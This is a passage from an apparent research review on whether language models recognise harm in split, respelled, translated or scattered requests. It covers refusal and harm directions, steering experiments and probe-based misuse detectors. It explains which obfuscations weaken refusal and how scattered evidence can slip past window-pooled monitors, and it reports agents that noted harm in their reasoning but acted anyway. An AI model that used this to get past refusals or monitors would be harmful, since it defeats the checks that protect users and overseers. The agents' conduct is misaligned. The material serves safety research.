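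The probe recognised every normal harmful prompt as harmful. When the researchers split the words at random, it recognised only 60% of the same prompts. Under splits that an automated search had selected for weakening refusal, the figure fell to 32%, although a second probe for the topic of the request did no worse than under random splits. Adding a refusal direction back into the activations made the model refuse again. This result makes it less likely that the first probe missed an intact refusal signal, and suggests that the signal had weakened.

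Wolf and colleagues further trained the model, using only harmless prompts, to behave the same way however a prompt was split. On split harmful prompts, this removed about three-quarters of the difference between the model's final-layer state and its state on the normal version. But the refusal probe became no more reliable under the searched splits, so bringing the internal representation closer to normal was not enough to restore the refusal signal. When the training also included harmful prompts, the probe still classified split requests as harmful.

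These splits broke words into adjacent pieces, so the model had to rebuild the words before it could understand the request. Scattering whole words avoids this but interrupts phrases and grammar.

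## Whether the model fails to read the request or fails to act on it

A model may answer a harmful request because it never represented the request as harmful, or because it did but that representation did not trigger a refusal. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) notes that the model's output alone cannot distinguish these failures. Researchers therefore have to measure the model's activations or test its understanding separately.

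If a model answers a scattered harmful request because it never combined the parts, the third view explains the missing refusal. If it combined them in time and detected the harm but still answered, the distance between the words did not cause the failure.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao and colleagues found that harmful requests that a model answered still looked harmful at the last instruction token, but looked like accepted requests at the last template token. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused looked harmless at the last instruction token, but like other refused requests at the last template token. The last instruction token therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the last template token whether the model will refuse it.

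The usual difference of averages gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Zhao and colleagues found that the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. However, the separation depends on layer depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the directions were closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in late layers.

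Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that experiment can't show that the two carry different information. Zhao and colleagues distinguished them with a reply-inversion test, in which they told the model to answer "Certainly" if a user's request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm then requires an agreeable reply instead of a refusal. Adding a direction that represents harm should push the model towards "Certainly", while adding one that promotes refusal should push it towards "No".

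For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it unchanged. For a request to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction pushed the answer towards "No".

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of a request and doesn't simply make it refuse. It is less clear what the refusal direction represents. A reader of the researchers' post objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. One of the researchers replied that the direction may work fairly shallowly, by making refusal-like words more likely.

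A later replication gave mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and, in an initial test, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In a stricter Llama test, with a random direction of the same size as a control, the harm direction flipped none of the answers and pushed them slightly the wrong way.

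To investigate which information refusal uses, Reblitz-Richardson also took 42 pairs of similar requests that OLMo-3-7B judged differently on moral grounds, and copied parts of the model's moral representation from one request to the other. Increasing the copied part from 1 direction to 16 raised its effect on moral judgement from 5% to 66% of the full effect. The effect on refusal reached 27% with three directions and then stopped growing. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal responded to the moral representation about as much as judgement did.

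The OLMo result is uncertain because the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. If it holds, a model could explain what is wrong with a scattered request when asked, yet fail to refuse it because scattering weakened the narrower harm signal that refusal depends on.

### When the harm signal is present but too weak

Research on translated requests shows that models can fail to refuse harmful prompts even when their activations distinguish those prompts from harmless ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with a lot of web text, such as English and German, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Amharic and Yoruba. A direction computed from the models'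 activations in the first group still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the second, with an AUROC above 0.85 for most languages.

However, the harmful prompts also had lower scores on that direction. A shift like this can prevent refusals without making harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5, and in English, harmful prompts score 6 to 10 and harmless ones 0 to 4. If every score falls by 4 in another language, harmful prompts score 2 to 6 and harmless ones −4 to 0. A probe with a cutoff of 1 would still separate them perfectly, but the model would answer most of the harmful ones.

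Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the direction back. Refusals often returned, though some prompts were still not refused, and languages with less web text needed a larger addition. They call it a harmfulness direction, but they built it from the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. The lower scores may therefore reflect a weaker refusal signal as well as weaker recognition of harm.

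These requests were translated rather than scattered, but scattering could have a similar effect if attention gathered only part of the evidence for harm. A successful probe on scattered prompts would then show that some information about harm had survived, but not that enough had survived to trigger a refusal.

### Requests that a model can decode but does not engage with

In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi tested models' understanding of a request separately from their replies to it. The study used ten open chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model received 200 harmful requests in each of six written forms, which gave 12,000 responses. Three forms were ordinary Arabic, Hindi and English. The other three respelled the same requests, using Latin letters for Arabic and Hindi and digits replacing some letters in English.

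The three pairs help rule out different explanations. Latin-letter Arabic has no standard spelling, so a model might fail because its training data contained too little of it. The Hindi respelling follows a fixed mapping, so a model could work out the original from the rules. Unfamiliarity with the language can't explain the result for English.

A language model sorted the responses into four groups. The table gives average percentages across the ten models.

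| Written form | Refused | Answered the request | Wrote about something else | Unusable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic, ordinary | 93.2 | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Arabic, respelled | 25.4 | 5.0 | 64.2 | 5.5 |
| Hindi, ordinary | 92.5 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Hindi, respelled | 31.8 | 8.7 | 57.5 | 2.1 |
| English, ordinary | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| English, respelled | 47.8 | 0.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 |

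Most of the lost refusals became off-topic text. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 1% of all responses, and in no more than 4.5% for any combination of model and respelling. Counting every missing refusal as harmful help would badly overstate how much harmful help the models gave. The responses stopped after 96 tokens, which could have hidden harmful content that came later, but a smaller run with 256 tokens gave similar figures.

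Bin Safi counts a model as engaging with a request if it answers or refuses it. But a model can refuse for reasons unrelated to the content, so engagement is an unreliable sign of understanding. Bin Safi therefore added two tests in which the model never replies to the request itself.

In the first test, the model had to convert the respelled text back into its ordinary script. With Hindi, five of the six models tested produced at least a rough match (a character similarity of 0.5 or higher, where 1 is identical) for more than 97% of the requests. A model can do this letter by letter, so the test shows that it can recover the text, but not necessarily that it can recover the meaning.

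The second was a multiple-choice test. The model saw a respelled request and four possible meanings, with wrong options chosen to resemble the right one. Bin Safi read the probabilities of the four answer letters directly, so the model had no chance to refuse. Each of 50 requests appeared four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, because small models tend to favour particular letters. Bin Safi excluded models that could not match a text to an exact copy of itself, which left 12 of the 18 combinations of model and respelling.

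In all 12 cases, the models identified the meaning more often than they engaged with the request, by 22 to 80.5 percentage points. Qwen3-4B chose the right meaning of respelled Arabic requests 78.5% of the time but engaged with only 4% of them. Some of this success may have come from matching similar sounds or letters. When the options were in English, models scored between 47% and 75.5% on the Arabic and Hindi respellings, still 15 to 53.5 points above engagement.

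The multiple-choice tests probably overstate what the models understand in an ordinary conversation, because recognising the right meaning among the options is easier than working it out unaided. The off-topic replies suggest that the models often hadn't worked it out. Across the ten models, those that engaged with more of the harmless requests in respelled Arabic also tended to refuse more of the harmful ones (a correlation of 0.96). This points to a general failure to read the text while replying, even though the models could often decode it when asked.

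### Decoding first, and what happens inside the model

If the models can decode these requests but usually don't, making them decode first should restore refusals. Bin Safi asked five models to rewrite each request in its ordinary script, then sent each model its own rewrite as a new request. With 50 requests for each combination of model and respelling, refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three.

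The largest gain was for Gemma-3-4B on respelled Hindi, where its refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%, compared with 100% for ordinary Hindi. Refusals generally rose more when models decoded the text better. When Llama-3.2-3B decoded respelled English poorly, its refusal rate fell from 74% to 42%.

This shows that refusal still works once the request is in familiar text. It doesn't show whether the dangerous words or the meaning triggers the refusal, because accurate decoding restores both. The view that refusal responds to words therefore predicts the same improvement.

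Bin Safi also tested whether the usual refusal direction causes the refusals that do occur on respelled requests. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the direction built from ordinary Arabic turned 100% of the refusals of respelled Arabic into answers, though the paper gives the number of refusals as 17 in one place and 7 in another. Removing the direction built from ordinary English turned only 12 of the same model's 41 refusals of respelled English (29%) into answers. Removing random directions changed no refusals into answers in either test.

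Bin Safi concludes that when a model reads the respelling well, refusal relies on something other than the usual English direction. Measured by counting refusal phrases, removing that direction flipped 93.5% of Gemma-2-9B's refusals in ordinary English but only 25.5% in the respelled version. This comparison is weakened by a separate test on ordinary English, where removing the direction flipped only 26% of refusals according to an AI judge. The English direction may have become less effective on respelled text, or it may never have controlled much more than the wording of the refusal.

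In another experiment, Bin Safi copied the final token's activation from a harmful request in ordinary script into the run on a respelled one. This restored refusal about as well when the two requests were unrelated as when they matched. The final position therefore seems to carry a general signal in favour of refusing and little information about the specific request. This fits Li and Harris's earlier result from copying that token's activation into a harmless prompt.

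None of these requests was scattered. Respelling makes individual words hard to read but keeps them together and in order, whereas scattering whole words leaves each one readable but breaks up their sequence. The refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of how models would respond to scattered requests. The distinction between what a model can recover and what it uses should still apply, however. A model might reconstruct a scattered request when asked, but otherwise reply to the filler.

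### Why a refusal does not prove that the model read the request

The opposite mistake is to treat every refusal as a sign of understanding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced letters with similar-looking characters in 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They measured the harm gap, the difference between the refusal rates for the two sets:

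$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

In ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. With the characters replaced, it refused 99% of both, so the gap was zero. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the altered harmful requests but only 30% of the altered harmless ones. Testing only harmful requests would have made the two models look almost equally good at recognising harm.

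The altered prompts also contained a template with a notice about the encoding and an instruction to work with it. In two of the four models tested, the template reduced the harm gap more than the altered characters did. With a different alphabet of mathematical letters, Llama's gap was 0.18 instead of zero. The result depends on the model and the encoding, so it may not hold for other kinds of unusual text.

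A harmless request used for comparison with a scattered harmful one should have the same filler and spacing. If a model refused both versions equally often, it might be reacting to the jumbled appearance or failing to parse the text. If it refused the harmful version much more often, that would be better evidence that it had read the request, although a difference in alarming words between the versions could also produce this result.

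### When the model recognises harm but still answers

Models sometimes give harmful answers because they fail to use information about harm. For example, in the layer-skipping models that Li and Harris studied, 62 of 200 harmful prompts led to harmful answers despite an early sign of danger.

Their other experiments help show when the failure occurs. On one set of harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 8% of the time, while a version that skipped layers did so 42% of the time. Running all the skipped layers while the model read the prompt reduced this to 10%, whereas running them only while it wrote the reply reduced it to 36%. Most of the benefit therefore came from processing the prompt, as the third view would predict. However, this processing also raised refusals of harmless requests from 12% to 28%, so some of the improvement may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

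Li and Harris then switched a single later layer on or off. This reversed the outcome in 7 cases and left another 170 refusals unchanged.

Weng and colleagues found both kinds of failure in disguised requests. They used probes on attention layers to score each prompt for recognition, and they also scored how strongly the MLPs promoted refusal. In the three models they compared, the type of disguise that most often drew harmful answers had the lowest recognition scores and fairly low refusal scores. Two other types had higher recognition scores, but their refusal scores were still low.

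The researchers also used these scores to decide which safety or helpfulness reminder, if any, to add to a prompt. The average error rate across harmful answers and two kinds of mistaken refusal was 30% with both scores, 35% with the refusal score alone and 38% with the recognition score alone. The two scores therefore seem to contain partly different information, though all the tests used complete requests disguised by wording or text.

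*SEAM* (2026) comes closer to scattering. It tested computer-operating AI agents on tasks where the facts that reveal the harm appear on different screens. Without written reasoning, the agents failed to mention the relevant fact about a person in 98.8% of the runs that ended in harm. When shown the same pages and asked for a judgement, they said to stop on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks, but also on 38% to 44% of very similar harmless ones. They were therefore poor at combining the facts even when asked directly.

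When agents reasoned in writing, they often connected the facts and identified the conflict but still took the action. This suggests that agents can fail to combine separate pieces of information in one setting and fail to act on the combined information in another. The evidence comes from what the agents wrote and did, but an agent might combine facts internally without mentioning them, and its written reasoning may not reflect what caused the action.

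### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If a model detects harm but doesn't use that information, training might help by strengthening the link between detection and refusal. Chua and colleagues first examined three types of disguised request that had drawn harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B. One type left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. Another suppressed the harm signal but activated the refusal signal, even though the model still answered. The third suppressed both.

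For the first two types, both signals became strong while the model was writing its reply. Chua and colleagues interpret this as recognition that comes too late to change the answer. But by then the text included the harmful reply, so the signals may have been a response to that reply rather than to the request.

Their training method, HARC, uses the harmfulness and refusal directions both before and during the reply. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the corresponding value for the refusal direction at the template token. For harmful prompts, training reduces the loss

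$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

The loss reaches zero when both values are at least the preset target $m$. For harmless prompts, a matching loss penalises positive values. Chua and colleagues apply the same idea to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Other parts of the training teach the model to write refusals and keep its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

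HARC reduced harmful answers across four types of disguised request, from 43% to 9% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63% to 13% in Qwen2.5-7B. It also reduced mistaken refusals on XSTest from 11% to 4% in Llama and from 9% to 3% in Qwen. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced harmful answers less and made mistaken refusals more common, so HARC's added losses seem to help the models refuse more selectively.

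The results are weaker evidence that harm recognition now causes refusal. The loss adds its two terms, so training can raise each signal without making one depend on the other. Training at only the prompt or only the reply also reduced harmful answers by a similar amount. Training at both positions mainly helped avoid mistaken refusals.

HARC helped least with requests disguised as computer code, where harmful answers fell only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the weak harm signal on such prompts, and argue that their loss has little effect on activations nearly perpendicular to the two directions. The formula doesn't support that second claim, because a cosine loss pulls hardest on an activation of a given length when the activation is perpendicular to the target. A simpler possibility is that the training data contained few requests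 of this kind, so the model didn't learn to recognise them.

A scattered request could present the same difficulty if the model never combines its parts. Strengthening the model's response to harm it recognises would then do little, and training would first have to teach it to combine the parts. HARC's training on the reply might help more when the model combines them only after it has begun to write, as in the initials case, but Chua and colleagues did not test such a request.

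## What a quiet refusal direction can and cannot show

Suppose a researcher scatters harmful requests across separate tokens and finds that the projection on the refusal direction stays low at the generation boundary. On the third view, this is probably because the model didn't combine the parts in time. But three other explanations fit the same measurement. The model may have recognised the harm and represented the refusal along a different direction. The signal may appear at another token position, or only after the reply has begun. Or the direction may work badly on scattered text, because researchers usually build it from fluent prompts.

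If the model refuses despite a low projection onto the refusal direction, the measurement missed something. If it answers, the low projection correctly predicted its behavior, but the cause is still unknown.

### More than one direction can produce a refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it stopped refusals of harmful ones, with little effect on ordinary answers. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call cones:

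$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The basis directions $b_i$ are orthogonal, and every combination with non-negative weights should affect refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, although more of the sampled directions had weak effects as the number of dimensions grew. An activation along $b_2$ has zero projection on $b_1$, so measuring only $b_1$ would miss it.

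Directions at right angles can still influence each other, because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one, the other often weakened in later layers. They therefore also searched for pairs in which removing one direction left the activations' alignment with the other almost unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, each with a clearly larger effect on refusal than a random direction.

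This is good evidence that different directions can control refusal, but weaker evidence that models use them separately. The researchers optimised all the directions towards the same sample replies, which they had generated with the ordinary refusal direction. The search could therefore have found several ways to influence one mechanism.

Other results suggest that a single direction is enough for most purposes. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that adding the main direction made Qwen3-8B refuse harmless prompts. Adding the second direction did so for some prompts but soon made the output unreadable, and the next three had little or no effect. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that one direction could both cause and suppress safety refusals in two small models, and that adding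 more dimensions helped little. However, different ways of computing the direction gave different directions that worked about equally well, so a direction that controls refusal may not be the only one that can.

Refusals for reasons other than safety are harder to capture. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not reliably control the resulting refusals, and removing the safety directions had little effect on them. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete or ambiguous requests. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

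Steering a model along the direction for incomplete requests made it produce short expressions of confusion. A model might respond to a scattered request with similar confusion while its safety direction stays inactive, and that would not be evidence of a hidden safety mechanism.

### Backup features

A model may also have backup routes to refusal that are normally inactive. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, to look for features that cause refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the features it identified (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter, and became active only when the researchers suppressed other features. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen active features almost never stopped a refusal.

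It is less clear that these backups detect harm. In Llama, about three-quarters of them became active on the template's system tokens, and nearly all of those did so at the beginning-of-text token. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so activity there can't depend on the request that follows and must come from the intervention itself. Many of the features also had descriptions about punctuation or programming.

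Suppressing features in the experiment blocks part of the refusal mechanism but leaves the request intact, so other parts of the network can still work out that it is harmful. Scattering, by contrast, may prevent the model from working that out, in which case a backup mechanism would have nothing to respond to.

### Signals at other positions and later in the reply

Results depend heavily on where researchers measure the signal. The shift that Zhang and colleagues measured predicted refusal at the generation boundary but barely at the harm word. In Weng and colleagues' reasoning models, the push towards refusal became strong only just before the answer.

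An extreme case is Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) computed a harm direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal direction by comparing replies that refused with replies that complied, at the point where the model gives its verdict. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed within 0.10 of zero at every layer, so a projection on one gives almost no information about the projection on the other.

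Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction at layer 10 of 19. Doing this in a single pass made refusal words more likely in the next few layers, but the effect disappeared by the output. When they added it again at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases.

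Refusal seems to develop as this model writes, so a measurement of the refusal direction before the first token could be low even for a request the model goes on to refuse. But adding the direction did not reliably cause refusals, so it may only accompany them. The researchers could not confirm the timing result in their second model because it does not write out its reasoning.

Written reasoning can also contribute to a refusal. Yang and colleagues steered a reasoning model's activations away from refusal on 100 harmful requests it had refused. The model then complied with 39% of them when its original reasoning stayed in place, 70% when they removed the reasoning, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning under steering. Given that new reasoning without steering, it complied with 48%. The experiment had no unsteered condition without reasoning, so removing the reasoning may by itself explain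 some of the rise to 70%. Still, the 48% result shows that the text alone can affect whether this model refuses. A projection measured at the end of the prompt would not capture that effect.

### Directions that do not transfer to unusual prompts

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared requests in ordinary chat with matched requests in which the model could use tools, such as to transfer money or retrieve patient records. Of the harmful requests that five models refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. In four of the five models, the projection on the refusal direction was lower with tools. In all five, a low projection helped predict unsafe calls, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

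To test whether the low projection caused those calls, the researchers restored it to its value $p_{\text{chat}}$ on the matching chat prompt and left the rest of the activation unchanged:

$$x' = x + \left(p_{\text{chat}} - \hat{r}^{\top}x\right)\hat{r}$$

This prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other four models, and usually because the model made no call at all. A quiet refusal direction can therefore be a useful warning that a model won't refuse, even when it explains only part of the failure.

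The fifth model, Llama-3.1-70B, had the opposite problem. Its projection hardly changed, yet 23% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls. A direction rebuilt from prompts with tools had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the chat direction, so the chat direction may have been the wrong one to measure. The prompts with tools were also worded differently, so the tools themselves may not have caused the difference between the two directions.

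Refusal directions transfer across some large changes in text. In two of the models tested in *Recoverable but Unused*, the directions from English, Arabic and Hindi had cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.98, and removing one language's direction stopped 33% to 92% of refusals in another. As described earlier, the English direction had much less effect on refusals of respelled English.

Respelling also changed which features were active more generally. The 100 most active features for a request overlapped by 0.21 to 0.54 between its ordinary and respelled versions, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 between paraphrases in the same script. The overlap fell as much for harmless requests as for harmful ones, so unusual text can change a model's activations for reasons unrelated to harm.

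### Prompts for a sound test

A sound test would start with two versions of each harmful request that contain the same words and the same filler. The filler would separate the words of the request in the scattered version and come before or after them in the contiguous version. Any difference in the results must then come from the arrangement.

Each harmful request also needs a harmless partner, scattered in the same way. This controls for the possibility that jumbled text lowers every projection. With $\bar{p}$ as the average projection, the share of the harm signal that survives scattering is

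$$\frac{\bar{p}_{\text{harmful, scattered}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless, scattered}}}{\bar{p}_{\text{harmful, contiguous}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless, contiguous}}}$$

Suppose the contiguous averages are 8 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones, and the scattered averages are 3 and −3. The harmful average has dropped by 5, but the gap is still 6, so the share is 1. If the scattered averages were 3 and 2.5, the gap would be 0.5 and the share about 0.08. As with the translated requests, a share of 1 doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the projection may still be too low to trigger one.

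A third set of prompts should contain the same dangerous words in the same positions but make a harmless request. If the projection is as high on these prompts as on the scattered harmful ones, the model may be responding only to the words. Such prompts are hard to write because a list of alarming words can suggest a harmful request even when the text doesn't make one. The bleach and ammonia comparison above avoids much of this difficulty.

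### Measurements and interventions

To check whether the signal appears elsewhere, researchers would need to measure it at the last word of the request, at the template tokens and throughout the reply. But once the replies to two versions of a request differ, a difference in the signal may come from what the model has already written.

Researchers should also rebuild the refusal direction from some of the scattered prompts and test it on the rest. If the new direction separates harmful from harmless prompts where the old one failed, and adding it makes the model refuse, the old direction did not transfer to scattered prompts. Testing on new prompts is essential because activations have thousands of dimensions, so with few examples some direction will nearly always separate them by chance. Weng and colleagues checked for this problem by training their probes on shuffled labels, and accuracy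 fell to about chance. Measuring several independent refusal directions would help rule out the possibility that the model refuses through a direction other than the original one.

Random directions are a control that tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter version of this control. They scaled up random directions until these changed the model's output on harmless prompts as much as their own direction did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the usual size. Their own direction still had a larger effect on refusal in every model.

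Removing a direction can lower a model's refusal rate more than removing a random one does, even if the direction isn't specific to refusal. When Gupta and colleagues removed a random direction from Llama-3.1-70B, its refusal rate stayed at 69%. Removing the refusal direction lowered the rate to 62%, and removing the direction of the model's average activation lowered it to 34%. The average-activation direction is therefore a useful control alongside a random one.

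A separate test, such as the multiple-choice test in *Recoverable but Unused*, can show whether the model can recover the request. If the model fails, there is little reason to look for a fault in the refusal mechanism. Passing is less informative, since the models in that study refused only 18% of the requests whose meaning they could identify and 8% of the others.

Finally, researchers can copy activations from the contiguous version of a request into the scattered one, a method called patching. If restoring only the projection at the boundary makes the model refuse, the low projection helped cause the missing refusal. If the model refuses only when the full activation is copied, the refusal depends on something the direction doesn't capture.

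Patching at the boundary can't show whether the model combined the parts of this particular request, because patching from an unrelated harmful request may restore refusal about as well as patching from the matching one, as it did with respelled text. To test for this, researchers would have to patch earlier, for example at the last word of the request in the middle layers, and check whether doing so activates features for the specific harm.

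If the third view is right, those features should be weak or appear late in the scattered version, even if the model can identify the request when asked. Supplying the combined representation earlier, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the initials case, should then make the model refuse.

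## How detectors add up evidence from separate positions

Some companies supplement refusal with probes that monitor a model's activations and flag conversations that look like misuse. Such a probe usually scores every token, then combines hundreds or thousands of scores into one verdict. The pooling rule, which specifies how to combine the scores, determines whether evidence at separate positions counts together. This rule is a short formula, so anyone can check whether it needs the evidence to be contiguous, whereas researchers have only partly traced how attention gathers information from separate tokens inside the model.

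### Pooling rules and their arithmetic

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B. Their probes looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Let $s_t$ be the score at token $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, with higher scores for more suspicious tokens. The two simplest rules take the mean or the maximum:

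$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad z_{\text{max}} = \max_t s_t$$

Rolling-window pooling averages the scores in every stretch of $M$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} s_{t-k}, \qquad z_{\text{window}} = \max_t \bar{s}_t$$

Attention pooling computes a second number $m_t$ for each token, which sets how much that token's score counts:

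$$z_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_t e^{m_t} s_t}{\sum_t e^{m_t}}$$

Top-K pooling, in the version that He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, propose, averages the $K$ windows with the highest averages, a set written here as $\mathcal{T}_K$:

$$z_{\text{top-K}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_K} \bar{s}_t$$

As an invented example, suppose a text has 200 tokens, of which eight score 5 and the rest score −1. The detector raises an alarm if the pooled score is above zero. Windows are 16 tokens long, top-K pooling uses $K = 8$, and the attention rule takes its weights from the scores ($m_t = s_t$).

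| Pooling rule | Eight tokens adjacent | Alternating with others | 25 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attention | 4.66 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| Best window | 2 | 2 | −0.625 |
| Top eight windows | 2 | 1.625 | −0.625 |

The mean misses the eight tokens because the other 192 outweigh them, while the maximum and this version of attention detect them. Their positions affect only the window rules. If the eight tokens alternate with others, they still fit into one window, but when they are 25 tokens apart, no window contains more than one.

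This arithmetic keeps the scores fixed while the tokens move, but in a real model moving the tokens also changes their scores, because each score comes from an activation that already contains context. If a token scores 5 only because the model has combined it with its neighbours, separating them could lower its score to 1, and even the maximum would then fall. But separated words can also produce a high score. In a text that mentions bleach early and ammonia much later, the score at "bleach" can't reflect the combination, because the model attends only to earlier tokens and the current one. If the model connects the two products at "ammonia", that one token could score high enough for a detector that uses the maximum to flag the text, however far apart the words are.

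McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe gave a request for help with harassing people a lower score when it followed a harmless request for a travel plan. The extra text may have diluted the pooled score, or it may have changed the activations on the harmful part. Researchers could separate these effects by recording each word's score in a contiguous request, moving the scores to the words' positions in the scattered version, and pooling them. Any difference between that result and the score of the real scattered text would come from the model rather than the pooling rule.

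### Requiring more than one suspicious window

Rules that favour the highest scores are prone to false alarms. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested flagged a harmless question about taking a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". In probes for biological and chemical weapons, He and colleagues found the same weakness. Harmless expert conversations on these subjects share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones. Earlier probes designed to score a conversation as it unfolds are especially prone to false alarms, because their training gives most weight to the few highest-scoring positions in the text.

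Top-K pooling makes that shortcut less useful. With $K = 8$, a harmful conversation needs high scores in eight windows, and a harmless one needs low scores even in its eight highest-scoring windows. Combined with a change to the training described below, this raised the share of harmful conversations detected at a 1% false-alarm rate by 35.55% over earlier probes of this kind (a relative gain, not percentage points). The earlier method's AUROC was already 97.4%, so most of the improvement came at the strict thresholds that matter when nearly all traffic is harmless.

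One suspicious passage is enough to satisfy the rule, because neighbouring windows overlap. Eight windows of 16 tokens can fit within 23 tokens, and a single extreme score raises all 16 windows that contain it. But averaging the top windows doesn't combine several weak signals that are far apart into a strong one, as the last column of the table shows.

The other change is a penalty on uneven evidence. During training, He and colleagues compute

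$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{\sum_t p_t\,(\bar{s}_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}, \qquad p_t = \sigma(\bar{s}_t/\tau)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, so $p_t$ gives suspicious windows more weight. The parameter $\tau$ sets how sharply it does so, and $\mu$ is the weighted average of the window scores. The penalty is large when a few windows score far above the rest, as happens when a lone technical term appears in harmless text.

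They apply the penalty only to harmless conversations. In a harmful one, the evidence may lie in separate places, such as a request near the start and a follow-up much later, and the penalty would teach the probe to ignore it. When they applied it to harmful conversations as well, detection of chemical-weapons misuse got worse in all three models, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. The drop for Llama 3.1 was well within the variation between training runs, so this is only modest evidence for the argument.

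In use, the probe also carries earlier evidence forward through a running average:

$$\hat{z}_t = \gamma\,\bar{s}_t + (1-\gamma)\,\hat{z}_{t-1}$$

He and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.1$, so a window's contribution falls to about 7% of its original value after 25 more tokens. Every higher value they tried made contributions decay faster and gave worse results in both domains. Earlier evidence evidently helps, even though this rule reduces its weight at the same rate whatever the intervening text contains.

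He and colleagues did not study harmful instructions divided among several retrieved documents, which would be a natural test of scattering. They name this as future work and expect that examining each part alone would often miss the harm.

### Dilution and false alarms in long texts

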